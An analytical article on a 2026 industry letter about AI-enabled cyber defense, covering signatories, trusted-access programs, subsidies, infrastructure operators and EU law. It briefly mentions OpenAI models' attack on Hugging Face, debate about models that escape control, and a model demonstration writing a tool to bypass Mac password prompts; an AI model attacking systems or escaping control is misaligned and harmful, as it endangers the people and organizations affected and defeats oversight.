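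In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) criticized limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", because attackers would use whatever tools they could get in the meantime. The plan does not name Glasswing, but the description fits it. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction as OpenAI. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* widened access to a newer model. On October 6, the company announced that Glasswing's members would move into a larger, three-tier program that security teams can apply to join. The letter's request for faster expansion therefore suited both companies, although they had started from different positions.

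Smaller defenders also need money. They can use OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, to request the subsidized access the company promised alongside the letter, but they may not receive it. On September 3, a week after the letter, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, a far more specific promise than anything in the letter. Part of that sum is access to OpenAI's own products, so the commitment presumably costs the company well under $1 billion.

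### Who decides

The developers choose the members of both programs. The letter asks governments to "expedite" the expansion, but it does not ask for a change in who picks members or suggest who should hear complaints from those turned away. In April, Anthropic wrote that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but the letter does not mention such a body.

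On August 19, eight days before the letter came out, several of OpenAI's approved users reported that they had lost Daybreak Blue without warning. They posted in a thread on the company's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. One had been using it since August 11, and another for more than a month. According to a notice in the thread, a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who needed to verify their identity again. The notice did not include the number of users affected or their countries, and the users who posted did not mention theirs, so it is unclear whether location played any part.

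Verifying again did not work for everyone. One user reported being rejected three times and then blocked from starting the process again. Another wrote that support staff had confirmed the technical fault but could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. OpenAI later wrote on its help pages, "This was our error", and apologized, but said that reapplying did not guarantee restored access. At the time, users could not appeal verification decisions.

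OpenAI said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and then removed the affected accounts. This suggests that the faulty process had approved some people it should have rejected, which would explain why they failed the second time. But one user complained that the new process marked every attempt as failed. Either way, a defender who had built the model into daily work could lose access to it overnight. The episode probably did not influence whether the companies in the comparison below signed, because they had joined as organizations and the removed accounts were individual ones.

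The US government also influenced who could use these models. In June, OpenAI limited the release of its new Sol model at President Trump's request, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two models offline to comply with the order on foreign users. Trump had also signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

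Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security company Corridor, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had read Amazon's analysis of one of the models and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Corridor signed the letter two months later. Companies in this position were partly asking governments to stop obstructing them.

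### Which participants signed

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published on April 16, lists 17 participants in Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic's announcement lists Glasswing's 11 launch partners. Five organizations are on both lists. The table compares the 23 distinct organizations with the 128-name list.

| Program and type | Signed | Did not sign | Share signed |
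|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber only: finance | Citi, U.S. Bank | Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | 2 of 7 |
| Trusted Access for Cyber only: technology and security | Cloudflare, Oracle, SpecterOps, Zscaler | iVerify | 4 of 5 |
| Both programs | Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia | 3 of 5 |
| Project Glasswing only | Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft | Apple, the Linux Foundation | 4 of 6 |
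| All named participants | 13 | 10 | 13 of 23 |

Nine of OpenAI's 17 participants signed, as did seven of Anthropic's 11 Glasswing partners. Ottenheimer, on flyingpenguin, counts eight signatories and four absentees for Glasswing, a total of 12, so he seems to have included Anthropic as a partner in its own program.

Some organizations with early access did not sign the letter, and those in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs were not noticeably more likely to sign than those in only one. Half of the organizations only in OpenAI's program signed, as did two-thirds of those only in Anthropic's and three-fifths of those in both. The groups are too small for these differences to mean much.

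The difference between sectors is larger. Among OpenAI's 17 participants, two of eight financial firms signed, compared with seven of nine technology and security firms. If nine of the 17 had been picked at random, two or fewer would have been financial firms only about 4% of the time. But a couple of late signatures from banks would narrow the gap considerably.

Of the 13 banks in Ottenheimer's table that OpenAI had not named in April, four signed, counting National Australia Bank. That is about the same share as for the seven it had named, two of which signed. The comparison is rough because some of the 13 also turned to OpenAI's models that year. Still, surprisingly few financial participants signed, given that OpenAI's April plan had made finance the first sector to get priority.

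Money may explain why some participants signed and others did not. A bank can use a restricted model only to protect itself and would gain little from wider access beyond safer suppliers, while a security company can sell services built on the same model. Five of the 17 participants were also named in August as partners allowed to sell services based on OpenAI's models. All five signed, compared with four of the other 12. OpenAI may also simply have found its business partners easier to recruit.

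The comparison covers only the participants that the developers chose to name. Glasswing had about 200 members after June, so its 11 launch partners are roughly one in twenty, and they are among the largest technology companies in the world. The June additions included power, water and healthcare organizations that Anthropic did not name. OpenAI presented its 17 as examples of organizations that had "signed up to support these efforts". That does not establish how many were already using GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's restricted model at the time, though Ottenheimer writes as if they all were.

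Ottenheimer concludes that the companies inside the programs are split on whether governments should expand them, but he again assumes that the absentees "declined", which no public record shows. These companies are more likely to have been invited than a water utility, because OpenAI already had contacts at eight of the ten. The other two, Apple and the Linux Foundation, were only on Anthropic's list. Even a company that said no might have objected to something else in the letter. It would also be odd for an organization that wanted these programs to shrink to join one.

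### Nvidia, Apple and the Linux Foundation

None of the three appears to have commented publicly on the letter.

Nvidia's absence is not typical of chip companies. AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Micron and Cerebras all signed, although Ottenheimer lists Intel, Qualcomm and TSMC as absent. Few of the letter's requests would be hard for a chipmaker to accept. Broadcom is the closest comparison because it was also a Glasswing partner, but it owns the Symantec security business and so had more to gain than Nvidia from a surge in security spending.

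One possible reason Nvidia did not sign the August letter is its support for open models, which it had set out in the July open-weight letter. But Microsoft signed both letters, and Nvidia was taking part in OpenAI's and Anthropic's early-access programs while promoting open models as an alternative.

A better explanation may be that Nvidia already led its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, and so had less reason to sign on to someone else's project. The same may be true of JPMorgan, which had its own coalition. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and neither company has given this as its reason.

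Apple's reason for not signing is unclear. It makes operating systems and a web browser, and Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Apple may have disliked OpenAI's August 10 post, which advertised GPT-5.6-Cyber by showing it agreeing to write a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting passwords on a Mac, a request OpenAI's other models refused. Google signed, although the same post describes how the model found two flaws in the JavaScript engine of its Chrome browser. OpenAI reported those flaws privately to Google, which could then fix them, whereas it used Apple's product in a public demonstration. Still, one example in a blog post is weak evidence of Apple's motive, and nothing else points to a particular reason.

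The Linux Foundation had already benefited from Glasswing and would have benefited from much of what the letter requests, including more help for open-source maintainers. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could combine to take full control of a machine, and the maintainers fixed them. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

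According to flyingpenguin, Apache and OpenSSF did not sign either, nor did the organizations behind Debian, Python and Rust. The Linux Foundation's absence therefore looks like part of a wider lack of open-source nonprofits among the signatories. Such organizations often answer to many members and volunteers, who may disagree about AI companies, so getting their agreement to a corporate letter could take longer than OpenAI allowed. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells Linux-based products, did sign.

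## Hospitals, water utilities and governments

None of the 128 signatories is a hospital, a water or power utility, or a government body. Among the signatories' main examples of what is at risk, only internet infrastructure has operators that signed, including the network companies Lumen and Deutsche Telekom.

Ottenheimer's table on flyingpenguin names some of the absentees, including 12 water and energy companies, such as American Water, Duke and Colonial Pipeline; 13 healthcare organizations; and ten government bodies, such as CISA, the FBI and Europol. Only about five of the healthcare organizations are known mainly for running hospitals or clinics: Ascension, HCA, Kaiser, Mayo and Britain's NHS. Most of the others make medical equipment or software, distribute drugs or insure patients. No hospital signed, but Oracle, a major supplier to hospitals, did. Oracle Health, which is part of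 Oracle and makes software for patient records, is one of the healthcare organizations in the table.

CPO Magazine's claim that energy companies signed does not match the 128 names, but its writer may have seen a later version. On September 3, when there were more than 150 signatories, OpenAI said they came from several fields, including "critical infrastructure". The later names could include an energy company, but the full longer list does not seem to be public. OpenAI's description would also fit Lumen and Deutsche Telekom, because communications networks count as critical infrastructure.

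### The Center for Internet Security and the network operators

The Center for Internet Security is the signatory closest to the threatened public services, and the only nonprofit that Ottenheimer could verify. It runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of public organizations about threats and helps them respond to attacks. MS-ISAC's members include utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. The Center for Internet Security knows these organizations' problems well, but its signature is not evidence that they agree with the letter.

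The center also needed money after CISA ended its federal funding agreement for MS-ISAC on September 30, 2025. Ottenheimer calls the letter's appeal for public funding the center's "own budget request". That is a fair point about the center's motives, although funding MS-ISAC would also help the local governments it serves.

A week after the letter, OpenAI announced a pilot project with MS-ISAC. They had probably been discussing it when MS-ISAC signed. If so, this matches the pattern among the security vendors, where companies that already worked with OpenAI were especially likely to sign.

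Past attacks do not explain which network operators signed. According to Ottenheimer, the hacking group Salt Typhoon spent a year inside AT&T and Verizon, and neither company signed. Lumen, which the original reporting named alongside them, did sign. Two of the 13 telecom companies in his table signed, or three if Nokia joined later.

### What officials and hospitals had already said

A week before the letter, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) publicly warned about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). SiliconANGLE named only three of the agencies and dated the advisory August 18, but Greig's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026) and *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, both date it August 19.

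The attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery. The agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later, and said that AI had dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to build such tools. Energy and water were among the six sectors the attackers targeted most, but healthcare was not. The agencies had no AI models to sell, and so no commercial reason to exaggerate the threat, but they described preparation rather than damage.

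Water utilities had also just faced a wave of attacks. In July, suspected Iran-linked attackers hit drinking water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In many cases they locked operators out of their networks, and several places temporarily lost their water supply. It is not clear how much AI contributed, but those utilities already had reason to take cyberattacks seriously before the letter.

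Hospitals were also worried about cyberattacks. *AHA President and CEO* (Paone, 2026), published on August 18, nine days before the letter, describes an opinion piece by Rick Pollack, who heads the American Hospital Association (AHA). Pollack wrote of a "troubling increase" in threats that summer from criminal gangs and state-sponsored hackers, and said criminals were using AI to make phishing messages more convincing and attacks more sophisticated. The AHA has also given a Senate subcommittee a statement on attacks by AI agents, according to its resource page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

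### Why they might not have signed

Ottenheimer considers two explanations, that the absent organizations were not invited or that they did not believe the forecast, but there are others. Pollack's association and the five agencies had publicly described much the same danger, and none of them is on the list.

Many utilities also took the subject seriously enough to meet OpenAI about it. Johnson (2026), citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* that Altman met US power companies in July to discuss using AI to protect the electrical grid. OpenAI held its second gathering of utility companies in the week after the letter. It said the participants came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together served more than half of the US population.

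These meetings show that OpenAI had contacts at utilities it could have asked to sign. There is no public record of whether it did. Even if it asked nobody, Ottenheimer's conclusion that the letter was only a sales pitch would not follow, since people often campaign for others who have not signed anything. But OpenAI would have missed an easy way to find out whether hospitals and utilities wanted the kind of help it was proposing.

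Within days of the letter's publication, OpenAI opened the list to applications, so hospitals and utilities no longer needed an invitation to sign. A lack of invitations therefore explains absences in August better than it explains later ones, at least among organizations that had heard of the letter.

Governments had the most obvious reasons not to sign. One set of the letter's requests is addressed to them, so a government that signed would be petitioning itself, as well as recommending the expansion of programs run by particular companies. US agencies are careful about such endorsements. Their August advisory named products from Claroty, Dragos and Nozomi Networks as examples of suitable monitoring tools, but included a disclaimer that this was not an endorsement. State attorneys general and members of Congress were also pressing OpenAI at the time about its models' attack on Hugging Face,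 which gave officials another reason not to sign.

Officials could support the letter's aims without signing it. Naz Durakoğlu, minority staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in September that the two parties broadly agreed that US infrastructure operators should adopt defensive AI tools. According to Johnson, she added that the parties still disagreed about regulation. CISA had also shown its concern by issuing the August advisory and shortening its deadline for dealing with serious vulnerabilities.

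Some of the same caution probably applies to public hospitals and the many city-owned water utilities. A city-owned utility might need approval from elected officials before endorsing a company's letter, and those officials would have had little time to give it before the first names were published.

Small organizations may also have had nobody free to deal with the request. The signatories write that security teams in critical infrastructure "have been historically under-resourced". A lack of staff is a plausible reason for a small town's water department, but it does not explain why American Water, HCA and Duke did not sign, since they are large companies with lawyers and press offices.

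Hospitals and utilities may also prefer not to draw attention to their security. Anthropic did not name the power, water and healthcare organizations that joined Project Glasswing in June, and OpenAI did not name the utilities at its meetings. Well-known names would have been good publicity for both developers, so the organizations may have asked to stay anonymous. If so, they would have had little interest in signing a public letter.

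Some hospitals and utilities may doubt the forecast, as Ottenheimer suggests, but he gives no examples. Others could accept it but disagree about what to do.

### Who should pay

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told CPO Magazine that the signatories should give free help to those who cannot pay, and acknowledged that some companies already do. But he said many of the organizations that the signatories want to improve are "understaffed, underfunded, and under attack".

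Donald McFarlane of Xcape saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in the letter. He wanted the signatories to contribute their own resources, and he objected to spending public money on AI for systems that still lacked basic protection. He would first take industrial controllers off the public internet, secure remote access, separate networks from one another, maintain backups and make someone responsible for each system's security.

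The five agencies gave utilities similar advice in August. Most of this work does not require an advanced AI model, although a model could help a small team find out what it has exposed. The signatories' general request for government funding is broad enough to cover this work, but for hospitals and water utilities specifically, they ask governments to provide "capable defensive AI, authorized testing, and hands-on support".

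OpenAI partly anticipated the complaint about money by promising subsidized Daybreak access alongside the letter, though SecurityWeek's account of the promise gives no amount. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Brockman announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, the $1 billion program, to 300 security leaders at OpenAI's headquarters on September 3. Only OpenAI made this commitment, so it does not address Strand's criticism of the other signatories, many of which also make a lot of money from security.

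OpenAI has not said how much of the $1 billion is access to its own products, and it describes the sum in two ways in its announcement. In one passage, the money also covers training, technical support and partnerships. In another, it is "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access", which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months. If the second description is right, the whole sum is access to OpenAI's own product, presumably valued at roughly its normal price.

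The announcement also doesn't make clear how much recipients will have to pay. After the attacks on water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in "no-cost" credits, Daybreak access and technical help. It calls the larger program "subsidized", which could mean free or just discounted.

Cheap access could still be very useful to a utility, whatever it costs OpenAI to provide. But recipients can spend the credits only on OpenAI's technology, and a utility that relies on Daybreak may have to pay for it when the subsidy ends. OpenAI has not said what happens then. The program meets McFarlane's demand that companies commit their own resources, and it also introduces OpenAI to many potential customers.

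OpenAI says it will give priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The list does not include hospitals by name, although they are the first example in the letter. Many hospitals could qualify as nonprofits or public bodies, and OpenAI mentions "health systems" elsewhere in the announcement.

### Partners and results

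The table shows what OpenAI has offered public bodies and infrastructure operators since July.

| Date | Intended recipients | Offer | Named partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 3 | States and utilities affected by attacks on water systems | Up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help | None |
| August 27 | Public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers, infrastructure operators | Subsidized Daybreak access, no amount given | None |
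| September 3 | Organizations with few security resources, first in the United States | $1 billion program | MS-ISAC |
| September 10 | US federal, state, local and tribal governments | No license fee, half-price usage, extra cyber defense support | US General Services Administration |
| September 23 | Ukraine | Daybreak access and more than $1 billion in subsidized tokens | Ukrainian government |
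| December 4 | California state and local agencies | ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage | State of California |

OpenAI's announcements name no hospital or utility as a partner. OpenAI's main American partner for cyber defense is MS-ISAC, whose parent organization signed the letter. OpenAI will give a first group of public agencies and water systems access to Daybreak, along with training and hands-on help checking the models' findings and coordinating repairs. Cybersecurity Dive calls this a six-month pilot, but OpenAI's announcement gives no length. The figure may come from OpenAI's six-month target for using the subsidized access.

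Representatives of two organizations that serve the absent sectors spoke favorably of the program. Brian Calkin of the Center for Internet Security told Cybersecurity Dive that AI had made it easier to automate attacks, and that state and local governments were among the most targeted organizations and the least equipped to respond. Errol Weiss, of the healthcare industry's information-sharing center, said subsidized access could bring essential security to the "last mile" of hospitals and healthcare organizations. Calkin's organization is a partner in the program, so his support is unsurprising. Weiss's comment is a more useful sign that people who work with hospitals wanted this kind of help, though he was discussing the program, not the letter.

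Johnson reported that OpenAI was pledging over $1 billion in subsidized tokens (units of model use) to support the agreement with Ukraine. This is probably the same fund OpenAI had already announced, because it had said on September 3 that it would soon extend the program to partner countries. If the money were new, OpenAI would have promised more than $2 billion in less than three weeks. If it is the same fund, American utilities would have to share it with Ukraine, which faces about 6,000 cyberattacks a year, according to one of its diplomats.

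The other two government agreements are less relevant to protecting infrastructure such as water plants, because they mainly make general AI tools cheaper. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the September 10 announcement, includes more support for public-sector defenders, but its main offer is a discount that waives the license fee for these tools, normally $15 per user per month. The company offered the same discount to every state and local government. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, published on December 4, presents similar terms as a new agreement with the state, for work such as reviewing documents and managing budgets.

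There is little evidence yet of what defenders have received. OpenAI said on September 3 that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. Its examples were cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement, not hospitals or utilities. It also said teams using its earlier help for water systems had developed patches and confirmed fixes while the systems kept running, but it did not name the teams or say how many there were.

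Besides access to models, many infrastructure operators need more workers who understand the physical systems they are defending, as Axios pointed out when the program began. Training in how to use Daybreak is unlikely to supply those workers.

OpenAI's six-month target runs until early March 2027. By early December, about halfway through, the company did not appear to have published how much of the $1 billion defenders had used or how many hospitals and utilities had joined.

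## Signatories outside the United States

About four in five signatories are American, although the letter they signed states that "a global response is necessary". On flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer sorted 108 of the first 116 names by country and compared the result to baseball's World Series. The share of signatories from outside the United States is only slightly higher in the copy of OpenAI's page that lists 128 names.

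| Home country | Among the first 116 names | Among the 128 names | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 90 | Adds Uber, Scale AI and Cerebras |
| European Union | 6 | 7 | Adds BBVA (Spain) |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 6 | |
| Israel | 4 | 4 | |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | Adds NTT DATA |
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | |
| India | 0 | 1 | Adds HCLTech |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | Loses National Australia Bank |
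| Not placed | 8 | 15 | |

Of the 113 later signatories whose country is known, 80% are American, almost exactly the share Ottenheimer found. The countries of the other fifteen are unknown, so the true share is between 70% and 82%. No known signatory on either list is from China, South Korea, Taiwan, Africa or Latin America.

Nokia, which CircleID named as a supporter on August 29, would be the first signatory from Finland and the eighth from the European Union. Samsung would be the first from South Korea, but the evidence that it signed is weak. The list later passed 200 names, and apparently no full copy was made public, so the American share could have changed a good deal by September.

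Ottenheimer does not explain how he chose each company's home country. He mostly seems to go by where a company is based, whoever owns it, and the table applies the same rule to the later names. Arm, owned by SoftBank of Japan, therefore counts as British, as do Darktrace and Sophos, both owned by the American firm Thoma Bravo. Counting by owner would cut Britain's total from six to three. Accenture is an exception, because he lists it as American although it is based in Dublin. Counting it as Irish would give the European Union eight of the 128 names. None of these changes would shift the American share by more than two percentage points.

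Some American dominance was to be expected because many of the largest software and security companies are American. Banking is a fairer test because every country has banks. In Ottenheimer's table, four of the ten American banks signed, compared with two of the ten foreign banks, including National Australia Bank. He chose the banks himself, so the difference may mean little, but it would be consistent with OpenAI having better contacts in the United States.

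An American company can also help many people abroad. Hospitals in many countries run Microsoft's software and would benefit if Microsoft made it safer. But the signatories also want governments to pay for the defense of essential services, and a list with so few local companies is unlikely to persuade a finance ministry in Brazil or South Korea to do so.

### AI developers in France and China

The four frontier AI developers that signed, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, are all American. Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China are not among the 128 names. Ottenheimer noted the absence of Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, but the frontier developer row of his table includes no Chinese company. The table lists Alibaba only as a retailer and a cloud provider. The AI companies he found on the list from outside the United States are smaller and build products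 with AI. They include Lovable in Sweden, whose product writes software, and the security startups Tenzai in Israel and Aikido in Belgium.

These absences matter because the warning is about models improving "around the world". Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that DeepSeek's R1 rivaled American models in early 2025 at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's Greg Brockman based his own case for urgency largely on open-weight models. If OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to give an attacker their most capable models, the attacker can still download another developer's.

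This gap most weakens the letter's requests to frontier developers, which include tracing AI agents, monitoring them continuously and giving governments credible threat assessments. If only American developers do these things, attackers can use models from elsewhere. The gap matters less for the advice to other organizations, because a hospital that fixes its systems is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

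A signature from Mistral or DeepSeek would also have strengthened the forecast. Both companies can test their own models and have fewer ties to OpenAI than Microsoft does, so agreement from either would have been better evidence than agreement among American companies that already work together.

Mistral does not seem to have explained why it did not sign. Like Meta, it is known for open-weight models, and it may have declined because it had little to gain from promoting its competitors' restricted-access programs. It is also possible that OpenAI never asked it to sign.

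A Chinese developer would have faced more obstacles. Under the terms on OpenAI's page, it would have needed approval from OpenAI, which had publicly accused Chinese developers of copying. OpenAI had sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. In 2025 OpenAI had also singled out another Chinese developer, Zhipu, as a Beijing-backed startup making significant progress, 杨沙沙 and 任重 (2025) reported in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

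Anthropic's accusations were more directly about security. *遏制中企?美国AI三巨头罕见合作* (倪, 2026), another Global Times article, reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of "industrial-scale" distillation attacks on Claude. Anthropic said models made this way could be used for cyberattacks, disinformation, military purposes and mass surveillance. It would therefore probably see the three developers as part of the threat the letter describes, and might not want their names beside its own.

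The letter's text might also have put off a Chinese company. It calls on governments to expand trusted access programs, but a Chinese company could hardly expect to benefit from them after the US government's June order against foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The request to "impose costs on attackers" would also be awkward for a Chinese company to endorse, since American officials often accuse the Chinese state of hacking.

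OpenAI has not published a rule against Chinese signatories, and there is no public record of a Chinese company applying. The obstacles make an application unlikely, but they do not show that OpenAI would have rejected one.

### How Chinese media covered the letter

Chinese outlets reported the letter quickly and mostly without hostility. Five reports from the first day summarize the warning and the requests fairly accurately. None mentions that no Chinese company had signed, and none quotes a Chinese company or official.

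TechWeb's *AI军备竞赛拉响安全警报* (2026), which the portal Sina carried, has the most dramatic headline, about an AI arms race setting off a security alarm, but the article itself is much calmer. It ends by saying that the attack on Hugging Face renewed widespread doubts about AI developing too fast while safety measures lag behind.

That attack was a common theme. In *OpenAI、Anthropic呼吁加强网络防御*, a short report for the financial site Wallstreetcn, 杨 wrote that recent incidents had led some technology and government leaders to call again for limits on AI. 张静 began with OpenAI and Anthropic finding common ground, then described both companies' accidents and the growing debate about regulating models that escape control.

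吕, writing for Yicai, was the most sympathetic to the signatories. She concluded that the technology industry was gradually reaching a broad consensus that AI's security risks are urgent, though she named only American companies. She also listed power grids among the services the signatories say are under threat, but the letter does not mention power grids.

Politics came up mainly in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI等100多家公司发表联名信 呼吁全社会集体防御AI黑客攻击* (2026). It noted that CISA had lost about a third of its staff the year before, and that neither CISA nor the White House had immediately responded to a request for comment. Both details came from a Reuters report, so they provide little evidence of Chinese opinion.

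Coverage of the August letter was milder than in April, when 倪 described the American developers' joint effort against distillation as an apparent attempt to contain Chinese companies. This may be because none of the letter's requests are directed at China. Reporters seem to have treated it as news about American companies rather than as an invitation to Chinese ones.

### What European law already requires

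European law already requires some of what the signatories want, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*, published by The Next Web on the day the letter came out. The two main laws are NIS2, which covers organizations that provide important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products that contain software.

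NIS2 took effect in January 2023. It sets security requirements for organizations in critical sectors, requires them to report serious incidents, and leaves national governments to lead the implementation, as ECSO's *Navigating Cybersecurity Policy in the EU* (2024) explains. It also requires senior managers to approve and oversee their organization's security measures, which is close to the letter's first request, that every organization make cyber defense a leadership priority.

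NIS2 is a directive, so each country had to pass its own law to implement it, with a deadline of October 2024. Several countries missed the deadline. Constantin reported that in July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court over the delay. In May, *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), a briefing from the European Union's foreign policy research institute, EUISS, found that implementation was still uneven.

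The Cyber Resilience Act applies directly in every member state and covers foreign companies that sell there. Since September 11, 2026, two weeks after the letter, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

These reports go to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main European base. That team normally passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, through a platform run by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The team can delay this if sharing the reports would be too risky, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition HPC comment on EU CRA delegated act*.

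| What the signatories want | Closest European requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders give priority to cyber defense | NIS2: managers approve and oversee security measures | National laws due October 2024 |
| Organizations fix their worst weaknesses and limit access | NIS2: organizations in critical sectors manage their security risks | National laws due October 2024 |
| Companies raise the security of what they build | Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and security updates | December 2027 |
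| Companies and governments share threat intelligence | NIS2: reports of serious incidents; Cyber Resilience Act: reports of exploited flaws | October 2024; September 11, 2026 |
| Governments pay for essential services' defense | None in either law | |
| Governments help expand trusted access programs | None in either law | |

Only the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September, and most of its requirements for secure products do not apply until December 2027. Constantin's claim that the act makes "much of that mandatory from 11 September" is therefore overstated.

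Her article and Ottenheimer's post also overstate the overlap on reporting. Ottenheimer writes that NIS2 and DORA, a similar European law for financial firms, already impose the incident reporting that the letter asks for. But the letter asks companies to share threat intelligence and AI developers to invest in "private disclosure", leaving them to decide what to share and with whom, and does not ask organizations to report incidents to the authorities.

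When the Cyber Resilience Act was still a proposal, EFF, an American digital rights group, joined 56 experts from Google, Trend Micro and other organizations in asking European officials to reconsider mandatory reporting of unpatched flaws. They feared that telling more people about the flaws would make attacks more likely, and that governments might use the reports for their own hacking. Google signed the August letter, as did Trend Micro under its new name, TrendAI. Both companies may prefer voluntary sharing to mandatory reporting, although the experts did not necessarily speak for their employers.

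European law may explain the low European turnout, but neither Constantin nor Ottenheimer quotes a company that stayed off the list because it already had these duties. A European company might think a voluntary letter adds little to rules it must already follow, or its lawyers might not want it to endorse a second, vaguer standard.

The European companies that signed are evidence against this explanation. Deutsche Telekom and BBVA work in heavily regulated industries, and SAP sells software across the European Union. Microsoft, Google and Cisco, which also signed, have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act too when they sell there. BBVA, Capgemini and Elastic, three of the seven known signatories from the European Union, come from countries that the Commission took to court. Seven companies are too few to tell whether the letter appealed more where the national law was missing, and these three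 do business in many countries.

Neither law gives a European bank or water utility access to the most capable American models, so a letter asking for wider access should also have appealed to organizations that wanted those models.

Contact with OpenAI may also have influenced who signed. Sophos, PwC and Capgemini, three of the 13 known British and EU signatories, had joined OpenAI's Daybreak partner program before they signed. But the only two named partners that did not sign, EY and NCC Group, are both based in Britain.
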